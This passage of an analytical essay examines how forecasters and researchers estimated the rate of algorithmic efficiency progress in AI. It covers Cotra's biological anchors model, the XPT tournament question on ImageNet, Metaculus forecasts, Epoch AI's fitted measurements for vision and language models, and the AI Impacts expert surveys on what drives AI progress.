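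A 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay found no shift since 2020 of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect. The closest was the arrival around 2024 of models that reason at length before answering, which the essay considers too small a change to explain the error in Cotra's forecast. Cotra's expectation of smooth, measurable progress mostly held up, but the rate was about 3x a year, much faster than the 1.3x she assumed. Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better before then. That argument implied earlier dates whichever way the technology developed, and the essay considers it basically right.

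Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed the model in 2022. With two more years of data, he expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving times of chip prices and algorithms, even though it used a broad distribution for the 2020 compute requirement.

With a fixed halving time of 24 months, for example, the compute requirement falls 32x in ten years. If the forecaster instead gives equal chances to 12 months and 36 months, which also average 24, the requirement is equally likely to fall 1,024x or 10x. The larger fall is about 30 times what the fixed value allows, and it produces the early dates. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet alongside the best guess, and anyone could enter other values. But the best-guess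 probabilities did not include uncertainty about the halving time, and that forecast gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median that Astral Codex Ten considers current in 2026. The essay suggests that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term.

### What Cotra changed in August 2022

Two years after finishing the draft, Cotra published an update that moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important change was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Cotra now thought automating most machine learning research would be enough, because it would speed up everything that followed. Little of the shift in dates came from a new view of past algorithmic progress.

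Cotra conceded that the algorithmic forecast had been a simple trendline, drawn without much thought. Cotra proposed improving it by modeling how progress responds to investment in research, a point that the researcher Carl Shulman had raised and Davidson had developed. If AI products became lucrative, research funding would grow faster than before, and AI systems might begin to do some of the research. Both would make algorithms improve faster than the old trend. In the update, Cotra treats this as a reason for earlier dates but does not give a new halving time.

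Cotra was more exact about chip prices. She found that the report had understated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of 10, so she corrected the starting point but kept the assumption that this amount doubles every 2.5 years. With a halving time of two years, algorithmic progress would take more than six years to lower the cost of training by the same factor.

Cotra also now gave significant weight to the idea that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would suffice, which meant shorter horizons and a much smaller compute requirement. In the 2020 table, however, the short-horizon anchor has a halving time of three years, compared with two for the medium and long horizons. Moving weight toward the short-horizon anchor without revising the halving times would have lowered the model's average rate of algorithmic progress, at a time when people close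 to the data were starting to think the rate was already too low.

One reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, at least until AI began to accelerate research. (None of the six anchors has a halving time of 2.5 years, but their weighted average is close to it.) The reader had heard from others, including Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, that newer data pointed to a doubling every year. A commenter who knew of no source except Hernandez and Brown replied that their paper also contained faster rates for Transformers and game-playing systems, and that all of them were faster than Cotra's figure. The commenter still somewhat agreed with Cotra's reasons for caution.

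## Tournament and platform forecasts from 2020 to 2022

Cotra's halving times were one analyst's judgment, but several dozen people forecast the same kind of trend in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October. For Question 48, they estimated the factor by which training efficiency on ImageNet classification would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. The latest available figure was Hernandez and Brown's 44x, from May 2019.

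### Who answered question 48

The tournament's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. They worked in teams, argued in writing, and produced a joint rationale for each question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organizers also tried paying bonuses for writing persuasive rationales and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, to test whether these skills were early signs of who makes reliable long-range forecasts.

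Far fewer people answered the questions on AI inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, counts 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts on each of the three questions that correspond to inputs of Cotra's model. Only 5 or 6 of those experts specialized in AI, too few to analyze separately, so the "expert" figures below come mostly from people with other specialties.

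Participants also debated less than the tournament's design suggests. A commenter on the announcement noted that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on an early forecast, then usually waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Their team was a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames. The organizers found that few people changed their minds. The median forecasts therefore probably reflect individual views more than extended debate.

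### The rates implied by the forecasts

Participants forecast factors, not rates. Hadshar inferred the rate from the growth between the two dates:

halving time = 6 years / log2(factor for 2030 / factor for 2024)

The superforecasters' median forecasts give a halving time of 1.6 years, or about 19 months. This implies that their median factor for 2030 was about 13 times their median factor for 2024, compared with about 23 times under Hernandez and Brown's 16-month trend. On a logarithmic scale, the superforecasters expected 83% as much growth as that trend would have given.

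Hadshar's companion post, which compares the forecasts with a different timeline model, gives ranges of 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year for superforecasters and 0.15 to 0.23 for experts. The other columns follow from those figures and from the superforecasters' halving times.

| Group | Halving time | Annual factor | OOM per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, median | 1.6 years | 1.5x | 0.19 |
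| Superforecasters, fast end | 1.5 years | 1.6x | 0.2 |
| Superforecasters, slow end | 3.4 years | 1.2x | 0.09 |
| Experts, fast end | 1.3 years | 1.7x | 0.23 |
| Experts, slow end | 2.0 years | 1.4x | 0.15 |

Only the fast end of the experts' range matches the 16-month trend. The superforecasters' range doesn't show that they were 95% sure progress would be slower than that.

Each participant gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile for each date. Hadshar calculated the fast end of the range from the growth between the group's median 95th percentiles for 2024 and 2030, and the slow end from the growth between the median 5th percentiles. This method can understate forecasters' uncertainty about growth. Suppose a forecaster's 5th and 95th percentiles are 100x and 1,000x for 2024, and 1,000x and 10,000x for 2030. Each percentile grows tenfold in six years, so the method gives a halving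 time of 1.8 years for both ends of the range. Yet the forecaster might well think that efficiency could go from 100x to 10,000x, which is a halving time of 11 months, or that it could stay at 1,000x.

Calculating a real interval for the rate would require knowing how each person thought the two dates were linked, which five percentiles per date don't show. The range still roughly indicates which way the group leaned. The companion post warns that it is not directly comparable with the interval in the other model, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, whose default rates were mostly higher.

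The superforecasters and Cotra hardly disagree about the underlying trend, although the superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years is shorter than any of Cotra's, which ran from 2 to 3.5 years. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters tended to be more conservative than Cotra on the other inputs. The tournament asked only about image classification, while Cotra deliberately slowed the measured rate to allow for a broader task. Hadshar estimated that this adjustment lengthened Cotra's halving times by a factor of about 1.7. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' forecast gives 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range.

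When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from Cotra's 2050 to around 2090, despite the faster rate of efficiency gains. The largest cause was the superforecasters' forecast of slower growth in spending, followed by their forecast of slower falls in chip prices.

### Why the teams expected a slowdown

According to Hadshar's summary of the rationales, the median forecast fell short of the trend because participants at or below the median assumed that the rate would fall. Those who extrapolated the past rate made forecasts above the median.

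Some of their arguments were about record-keeping. The question relied on OpenAI's table of efficiency records, and one team noticed that nobody had submitted an entry to it. Another team's lowest forecasts came from a member who tried to allow for long periods without improvement, since the table had few data points and rarely changed. A third team said its low forecasts assumed that nobody would do further work in the area. These are sensible reasons to expect a low number in the table, but they are very little evidence of how fast algorithms were improving. A forecaster could believe that training methods were improving quickly and still predict that the recorded factor would barely move.

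Other arguments were about the technology:

- Researchers were concentrating on very large models, so efficiency on an old benchmark might not improve even as a by-product.
- Users might need accuracy more than efficiency, and researchers would follow them.
- There might be a hard limit on how little computation it takes to learn a good image classifier.
- A move toward AI that can explain its decisions might require more computing power.

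One team argued that a "rate of 44X" is hard to sustain and that such rates usually revert to the mean, though it added that the technology was young enough for the trend to continue. But 44x was the total gain over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. That was slower than Hernandez and Brown's rates for translation and Go, so reverting to the mean would not necessarily have meant slower progress.

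The arguments for fast progress were also mixed. One team thought efficiency would matter more as growing models reached the limits of available compute, which is a good reason to expect research effort on efficiency. Another cited quantum computing, which would be a hardware change and doesn't clearly belong in a count of training operations. The most concrete evidence was a public leaderboard on which several newer models had good top-5 accuracy and used far fewer operations than EfficientNet, the record holder. If operations per image were a good guide to training efficiency, there might already have been large gains that nobody had entered in OpenAI's table, but that measure leaves out the number of passes through the data.

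One team concluded that "no one seems to know" what will happen, and thought stagnation might be just as plausible as further exponential growth.

### One team's extrapolation

The clearest calculation in the rationales extrapolates from the 44x improvement over seven years. Four more years at that pace multiply efficiency by 8.7, and ten more years by 222. Multiplying each by 44 gives 382x for 2024 and 9,768x for 2030.

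The team's arithmetic is right, but its starting date is wrong. It counted four years to the end of 2024, and so started at the end of 2020, although the 44x figure dates from May 28, 2019. In effect, it assumed 19 months without progress. The table shows what the trend implies from different starting dates. One is the tournament's closing date, which someone might choose because OpenAI's table still showed 44x then.

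| When efficiency stood at 44x | Halving time | End of 2024 | End of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2020 (the team's assumption) | 15.4 months | 382x | 9,768x |
| May 2019 | 15.4 months | about 900x | about 23,000x |
| May 2019 | 16 months | about 800x | about 18,000x |
| End of October 2022 | 16 months | about 140x | about 3,100x |

Forecasters who agreed on the rate could therefore give answers for 2024 that differed by a factor of six, so a low factor for 2024 is weak evidence that a forecaster expected slow progress. This is a good reason to prefer Hadshar's method, because the growth between 2024 and 2030 is nearly the same in every row.

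### Whether question 48 has an answer

The 2024 half of the question should have resolved at the end of that year. A January 29, 2025 copy of OpenAI's table still lists EfficientNet first, at 44x. A literal reading of the question therefore gives 44x for 2024, so any forecast of an improvement was too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's public summary of questions resolved by mid-2025 gives no result for question 48, and it is unclear whether the organizers ever settled it.

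Efficiency may have improved even though nobody updated the table, and the improvement could be estimated from later measurements instead. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI analysis from December 2022 that put the halving time for image classification at nine months. If that rate had applied from May 2019, efficiency would have reached roughly 7,700x by the end of 2024. But the analysis has a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, and a halving time of 25 months would give only about 280x.

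Even the team's central estimate of 382x is hard to believe for this target. AlexNet used about 69 billion operations per training image over its whole training, and EfficientNet-b0 used 1.56 billion over four passes. A model that used as many operations per pass as EfficientNet-b0 but learned the task in one pass would need 0.39 billion, a gain of 178x. A gain of 382x would require a model that learned in one pass with less than half as many operations. A gain of 7,700x would leave about 9 million operations per training image, around 1% of what AlexNet used in a single pass over an image. These are not strict limits, because a developer could train on only some of the images. But the participants who worried about a floor had reason to, and the floor was much nearer for AlexNet's accuracy than for the accuracy of newer models.

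The rules for OpenAI's table made large gains even harder. Entrants could train only on ImageNet images, though they could alter them automatically to add variety. This excluded gains from collecting better training data, which Patel and Han later found to be the larger source of progress in language models.

The forecasts for 2024 therefore cannot be scored with any confidence. They were too high if judged by the table and probably too low if judged by Epoch AI's rate. The inferred rate is easier to compare with other evidence. Against a halving time of nine months, the superforecasters' 1.6 years amounts to 47% of the measured growth, or between 21% and 130% across the 95% interval. However, the forecast covers 2024 to 2030 while the measurement covers earlier years, and the forecast could still prove right for image classification.

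### How the tournament's other AI forecasts did

Participants' forecasts of benchmark scores have clearer outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four concerned AI performance: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the date when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An AI system reached that level in July 2025.

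| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, superforecasters by more. The averages come from only these four questions, which are not independent because a year of unexpectedly good language models would raise all the scores. Still, the superforecasters made a large error in giving a 2.3% chance to an outcome that occurred.

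The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public.

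The study also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The group median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. This is some evidence against the participants who expected algorithmic progress to slow but had no specific reason to, but it is weaker because the Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the rules' success to questions about unlikely events that didn't occur and quantities that change slowly.

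These results cannot show how far participants misjudged algorithmic progress alone. Scores can rise because of more efficient training, more compute or methods applied after the main training run, and participants were also wrong about compute. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar observes that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far was already higher. A participant who forecast algorithmic progress correctly but expected training budgets to stay near $35 million would also have predicted scores that were too low.

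### Metaculus on accuracy and efficiency

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, ran a series of AI questions called Forecasting AI Progress in these years. Many were about the best score on an image or language benchmark at a future date. None seems to have covered the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The closest question was whether high-impact research on reducing the amount of data needed to pretrain large language models would appear before 2026. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gives the community forecast as 65%, from 31 forecasters. Needing less data would reduce training compute if the model stayed the same size, but the forecast doesn't include a rate of improvement, and whoever resolves the question has a lot of discretion over what counts as "high-impact".

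The accuracy questions on ImageNet are easier to score. In December 2020, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be* (2020) asked for the highest top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is correct, as of June 14, 2021. The 74 forecasters predicted 86.6%, and the result was 86.78%. For January 14, 2022, the community forecast from 48 forecasters was 87%, and the result was 88.3%. The best model therefore made about 10% fewer errors than the second forecast implied, and its accuracy was above the 90th percentile of the community's distribution.

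On a broader measure, forecasters instead slightly overestimated progress. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index be* (2021) asked about an index of image classification results two years ahead. The 33 forecasters' median forecast was 131 for February 14, 2023, and the index reached 128.94, well within the middle half of the forecast distribution.

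Over the whole series, forecasters' misses were more often underestimates of progress than overestimates. The result was better than the community's 75th percentile on 15 of 32 benchmark questions and worse than the 25th percentile on 7, while perfectly calibrated forecasts would put about 8 in each group. Many of the surprises were on short-range questions where the community had clustered tightly around the existing record and a new paper then beat it. The 32 questions cover the same few benchmarks at different dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated questions would.

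Metaculus forecasters nonetheless did comparatively well in a separate contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran on benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Superforecasters recruited through Hypermind, another forecasting platform, made the largest errors. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, though machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by then.

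These accuracy forecasts don't measure efficiency, since a record score can come from a larger model or more training images. Metaculus also asked about the size of the largest training run, which forecasters overestimated. The community's median was 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for January 2022 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ for February 2023, while the questions resolved at 1.2 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴. So for January 2022, forecasters expected more compute than anyone used and a lower ImageNet score than someone achieved. This would be consistent with underestimating algorithmic progress, but the evidence is weak because the largest training runs produced language models while the ImageNet record belonged to an image classifier, and different people answered the two questions.

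## The new measurements of 2022 to 2024

The nine-month halving time that Hadshar cited comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, a December 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI. The study measured progress on ImageNet, the task behind the 16-month figure, but with a different method. In March 2024, Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied a similar method to language models. These two studies replaced the 2020 measurement as the usual standard. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model takes its baseline rate of 0.4 OOM, or 2.5x, a year from the vision study, and people often quote the language study's halving time of about eight months as the rate for AI in general.

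### A curve fitted to published image classifiers

Instead of training models themselves, as Hernandez and Brown did, Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing dataset of 124 ImageNet models. They used each model's year, final accuracy, number of training images and estimated training compute. They took at most three models from any paper and left out re-implementations of older models, because they found the reported accuracies unreliable. They also left out models designed by automated search, which would exclude EfficientNet, the endpoint of the 44x trend.

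They then fitted one equation to all the models at once:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(images)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Compute and images are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used. Since the two factors multiply, a model short of either compute or images can't be very accurate. The year terms allow a later model to be more accurate with the same compute and images.

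The best-fitting values were 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute. One year of progress adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or about 0.107. A year of progress equals about one and a half doublings of compute, so the compute needed halves about every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of the data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. That is a gain of 2.5x per year, with a range of 1.4x to 10x. The year term for data was small and might be zero, so nearly all the measured progress reduced the compute needed rather than the number of images.

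### The equation for language models

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 language models and could use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They took most of the results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, a long-used text collection. All three measure how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model's average error is called its loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

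They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022 with the Chinchilla model, and let each part of it improve with time:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens of training text, and Y the publication date, counted from a reference year Y₀. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited text. The two exponentials are new, and they shrink those errors by a fixed percentage each year at rates a and b.

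Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of this equation and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives each test its own A and B and sets E to zero, because the data can't determine it. Putting E back in raised the halving time only from 8.4 to 8.8 months. Controlling for differences in vocabulary gave 8.0 months. All of these variants use mostly the same models and assume a similar curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

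### Two models with the same loss

The preprint's estimates are α = 0.068 and a = 0.004 for parameters, and β = 0.040 and b = 0.036 for data. Suppose one developer trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens in 2019, and another wants to reach the same loss in 2022.

Over three years, the parameter error shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.012), or about 1%, and the data error by e^(−0.108), or about 10%. The second developer can give up these gains by using a smaller model and less text:

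- Parameters can fall by a factor of e^(0.012/0.068) ≈ 1.2, to 840 million.
- Tokens can fall by a factor of e^(0.108/0.040) ≈ 15, to 2 billion.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so it falls by a factor of about 18, from 1.8 × 10²⁰ to 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is one halving every 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues report across resamples.

A 10% improvement becomes a 15-fold saving because the exponent on data is small. Adding text lowers the loss very slowly, so matching even a slight improvement from another source takes much more text. The halving time therefore depends as much on the estimated value of extra data as on how quickly models improved.

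The version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024 shows how much this matters. The yearly improvement b hardly changed, from 0.036 to 0.038, but the data exponent fell from 0.040 to 0.030. With the new values, the same three years save about 43x instead of 18x. The preferred halving time dropped to 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3. The abstract still gives about eight months, which matches the 7.5 months they found by pooling different versions of the equation. A forecaster who assumed 16 months expected about half the growth rate implied by eight months, but only 38% of the rate implied by 6.1 months.

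The equation is also a poor guide to where the savings came from. In the preprint, neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero. Resamples with a high value for one have a low value for the other, and only the combined rate is reasonably stable. Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI in 2026 that most fits attributed the gains to data, but that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift them to parameters.

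### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues compared the contributions of compute and algorithms in two ways. The first extends the trends over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. By this estimate, algorithmic progress had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000x, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. Those gains are 4.3 and 6 orders of magnitude, so algorithms supplied about 42% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues caution that no pair of models in their data shows a compute saving of even 10,000x.

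The second way divides up the improvement in performance between two particular models. It starts with the older model, switches the parameters, data and efficiency gains to the newer model's values one at a time, and records how much the predicted performance improves at each step. The improvement at each step depends on the order of the switches, so the method averages over every order. (These averages are called Shapley values, a concept from game theory.) This method attributed 5–40% of the improvement to algorithms and the other 60–95% to larger models and datasets.

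The share of improvement due to algorithms depends heavily on which models one compares. In the preprint, algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement between recurrent networks from 2012 and 2016, which use an older design that reads text one step at a time, but only 5% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 a year later. Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar decline in vision, from 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 to 25% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a later, larger model. Epoch AI's summary of the vision study attributes roughly 45% of the overall improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data.

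Algorithms' share of the gains can fall even when algorithmic progress doesn't slow down. Developers were doubling their training compute about every six months, or 4x a year, so algorithms could improve by 3x a year and still account for less than half of the gains. Ho and colleagues favor this explanation because they found no clear slowdown in their data after the Transformer arrived.

### The Transformer and better-balanced training

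To estimate the effect of the Transformer, Ho and colleagues added a factor to the equation that lowers the predicted loss of every model with that design. The dataset had 103 Transformers and 127 other models. The fitted factor lowers the loss by 4.6%. To get the same improvement without the Transformer, a developer at today's largest scales would need 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x). If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, 7.2x is about two years of ordinary progress. The published version raises the estimate to 9.6x.

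These figures are well below the 61x that Hernandez and Brown found for translation. But they compared two particular systems three years apart, so their figure includes whatever else improved in the meantime.

The other innovation they examined was the Chinchilla result. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and that a smaller model trained on more text would reach a lower loss with the same compute. In the preprint, the estimated compute savings from this rebalancing are 1.75x at the scale of GPT-2 and 4x at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. In the published version, they are only 1.25x and 1.6x. In a summary of the preprint, Ho and colleagues had described the change as worth 8 to 16 months of progress. At the published rate of 6.1 months per halving, the revised savings are worth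 two to four months.

### Why the new rates are faster than 16 months

One possible explanation is that language improved faster than vision, and the six-month halving time for translation in the 2020 paper supports this. But it can't explain the vision study, which used the same ImageNet test as Hernandez and Brown and still found a halving time of nine months.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the main reason is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Early models can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so later methods save little. A hard target might take early models an almost unlimited amount of compute, so later methods seem to save enormously. An equation fitted to every model isn't tied to one low target. To illustrate the point, they used their fitted model to estimate halving times for five targets:

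| Share of images classified correctly on the first guess | Halving time (months) |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The easy target explains very little of the gap. Progress here is faster for harder targets, but even at AlexNet's score of about 63%, the halving time is under eight months, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured.

The last row probably reflects the form of the equation more than the technology. In the equation, accuracy can't exceed σ(D), however much compute a developer uses. With AlexNet's training set, the fitted value of σ(D) is about 0.86 in 2012 and 0.88 in 2022. The compute required approaches infinity as accuracy nears this limit, so a tiny rise in the limit appears as a very large reduction in compute.

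Direct measurements give the claim even less support. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time at the harder ResNet-50 level as at AlexNet's level. For language, Ho and colleagues measured how fast compute fell across models that reached about the same loss in different years. The halving time was 5.9 months around GPT-2's level and 14.9 months around a slightly higher, overlapping range of losses. The effect of difficulty, if there is one, is smaller than the noise in these comparisons. The claim is plausible for targets near the limit of what older methods could do, but there is little evidence for it elsewhere.

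The different periods don't explain much either. The 2020 measurement stops in 2019, while the language data run to 2023, so a recent acceleration could have raised the later estimate. Ho and colleagues tested for this by allowing the rate to change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always faster after the break, but much faster only when the break was in 2017. They don't consider this strong evidence of a speedup, and their data might be too sparse to reveal a modest one.

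Retraining old models tends to understate progress, because the modern versions include later improvements. Hernandez and Brown believed that their copy of AlexNet started training from better initial settings than the original. They also pointed out that AlexNet was the only model in the comparison that anyone had heavily tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu add that re-implementations benefit from faster software libraries. I don't think this explains much of the gap, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time.

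The statistical fit has the opposite problem, because its data don't include old methods at new levels of performance, so researchers have to infer those results from the assumed curve.

The language study applied both approaches to similar data. In the published version, Ho and colleagues repeated their direct check and found halving times of 11.7 months at the level of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, and 16.6 months at the level of ALiBi, a later model. Both are much longer than the fitted estimate of 6.1 months. Ho and colleagues don't rely on the direct check because few models qualify and the result depends on the reference model. Still, by that check, a forecaster who assumed a halving time of 16 months expected between 73% and 104% of the growth, so whether the forecast was too slow can depend on the method.

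The error ranges also overlap. As Epoch AI notes, 16 months lies comfortably within the vision study's interval.

### Separating time from scale

The most serious weakness that Ho and colleagues acknowledge is that algorithms improved at the same time as training runs grew. A 2023 model usually uses newer methods and far more compute than a 2015 model, so its lower loss could come from either.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that compute grows 4x a year and the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.10 a year. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to a small power, that exponent determines how much of the 0.10 is due to compute, and the rest must be algorithmic progress.

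| Assumed exponent on compute | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall due to algorithms | Implied halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 13.6 months |
| 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.5 months |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 4.3 months |

All three rows fit the overall trend equally well. Only models that depart from the trend, such as small and large models from the same year, can distinguish between the rows. The dataset contains such models, but about 80% of those with known compute fall between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which quite different scaling laws look alike.

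Comparing models from the same year also requires assuming that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho conceded that this is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit attributes some algorithmic gains to compute and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with little compute had the better methods. Ho cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, and calls the criticism potentially devastating.

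Differences in testing add more noise. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, by around 10%. In one experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered a model's perplexity on WikiText, a test made of Wikipedia articles, from 8.27 to 5.59. That 32% drop is equivalent to more than three years of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues expect such effects to distort only a small number of their models. But the equation can't distinguish better data from better algorithms, and it leaves out improvements made after pretraining.

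Erdil and Besiroglu had similar trouble and less data. Several very different sets of values fitted their models about equally well, and the best fit jumped from one set to another in 2–5% of resamples. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that progress was constant. Both studies also assume that a new method saves the same share of compute at every scale, which later critics disputed.

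By 2026, Epoch AI gave the language study's result as 3x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 64x after an update to the data. The slow end corresponds to a halving time of about 20 months.

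## What surveyed researchers said about algorithms versus hardware

Machine learning researchers gave their views on what had driven AI progress years before Ho and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed. Katja Grace, who wrote the 2013 survey of six domains, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI with colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It is best known for respondents' estimates of when machines will outperform people at every task, but Grace and her colleagues also asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with less of each of five inputs, including algorithms and cheap hardware. There was little other evidence when the series began. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) reports that there had been little formal analysis of what drove progress, and apparently much disagreement.

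### The five questions and the median answers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces the questions in full. For algorithms, respondents had to suppose that the previous ten years had brought only "half as much progress in AI algorithms", which they could picture as "conceptual insights being half as frequent". They then gave a percentage in answer to "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" The organizers acknowledged that "progress in AI capabilities" is imprecise and asked respondents to use whatever meaning came naturally.

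For hardware, respondents read that computing costs had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and had to imagine that they had instead fallen by "only a factor of 5", around half as far on a logarithmic scale. The 2022 version replaced the ten years with "the last n years". This probably made little difference, because someone who thinks prices halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra did, would take n to be about 11.

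| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Number answering, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing costs | A 5-fold fall instead of a 20-fold fall | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| Training data | Half as much effort to make datasets larger and more available | 40% | 71 | 50% |
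| Funding | Half the budget in academic and industry labs | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Researcher effort | Half as many researchers of the same quality | 30% | 71 | 25% |

Far fewer people answered these questions than took the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had 352 respondents, 21% of the 1,634 authors contacted. Only some respondents received the input questions, and each of them saw a random three of the five. AI Impacts' follow-up, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, had 738 responses, a rate of 17%, but doesn't give the number of people who answered each input question.

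*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The paper shows the answers about inputs to AI progress in a chart and gives only their ranking in the text. Computing costs ranked first, as in 2022, and algorithms and researcher effort ranked last.

Algorithms fell from a tie for first place in 2016 to a tie for second in 2022 and then to one of the bottom two places in 2023. The first shift could easily be due to chance. With 64 answers, a 95% interval for the median runs from about the 38th to the 62nd percentile of the answers, and people tend to write round numbers, so the median can jump by 10 points when a few people answer differently. The 2023 round also surveyed researchers from six publication venues instead of two, although where Grace and colleagues checked, respondents from the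 original two had opinions very similar to the full sample's.

### Why an answer is neither a share nor a rate

Each answer is a guess about how the past would have gone differently, and the five guesses need not add up to 100%. Suppose progress were the product of the five inputs, so that losing half of any one of them lost half of everything. A consistent respondent would write 50 five times, for a total of 250. If progress were instead the sum of five equal and independent contributions, the same respondent would write 10 five times, for a total of 50. The medians add up to 210 in 2016 and 220 in 2022, much closer to the first case. (These totals combine different people's answers, so they don't represent any one person's view.)

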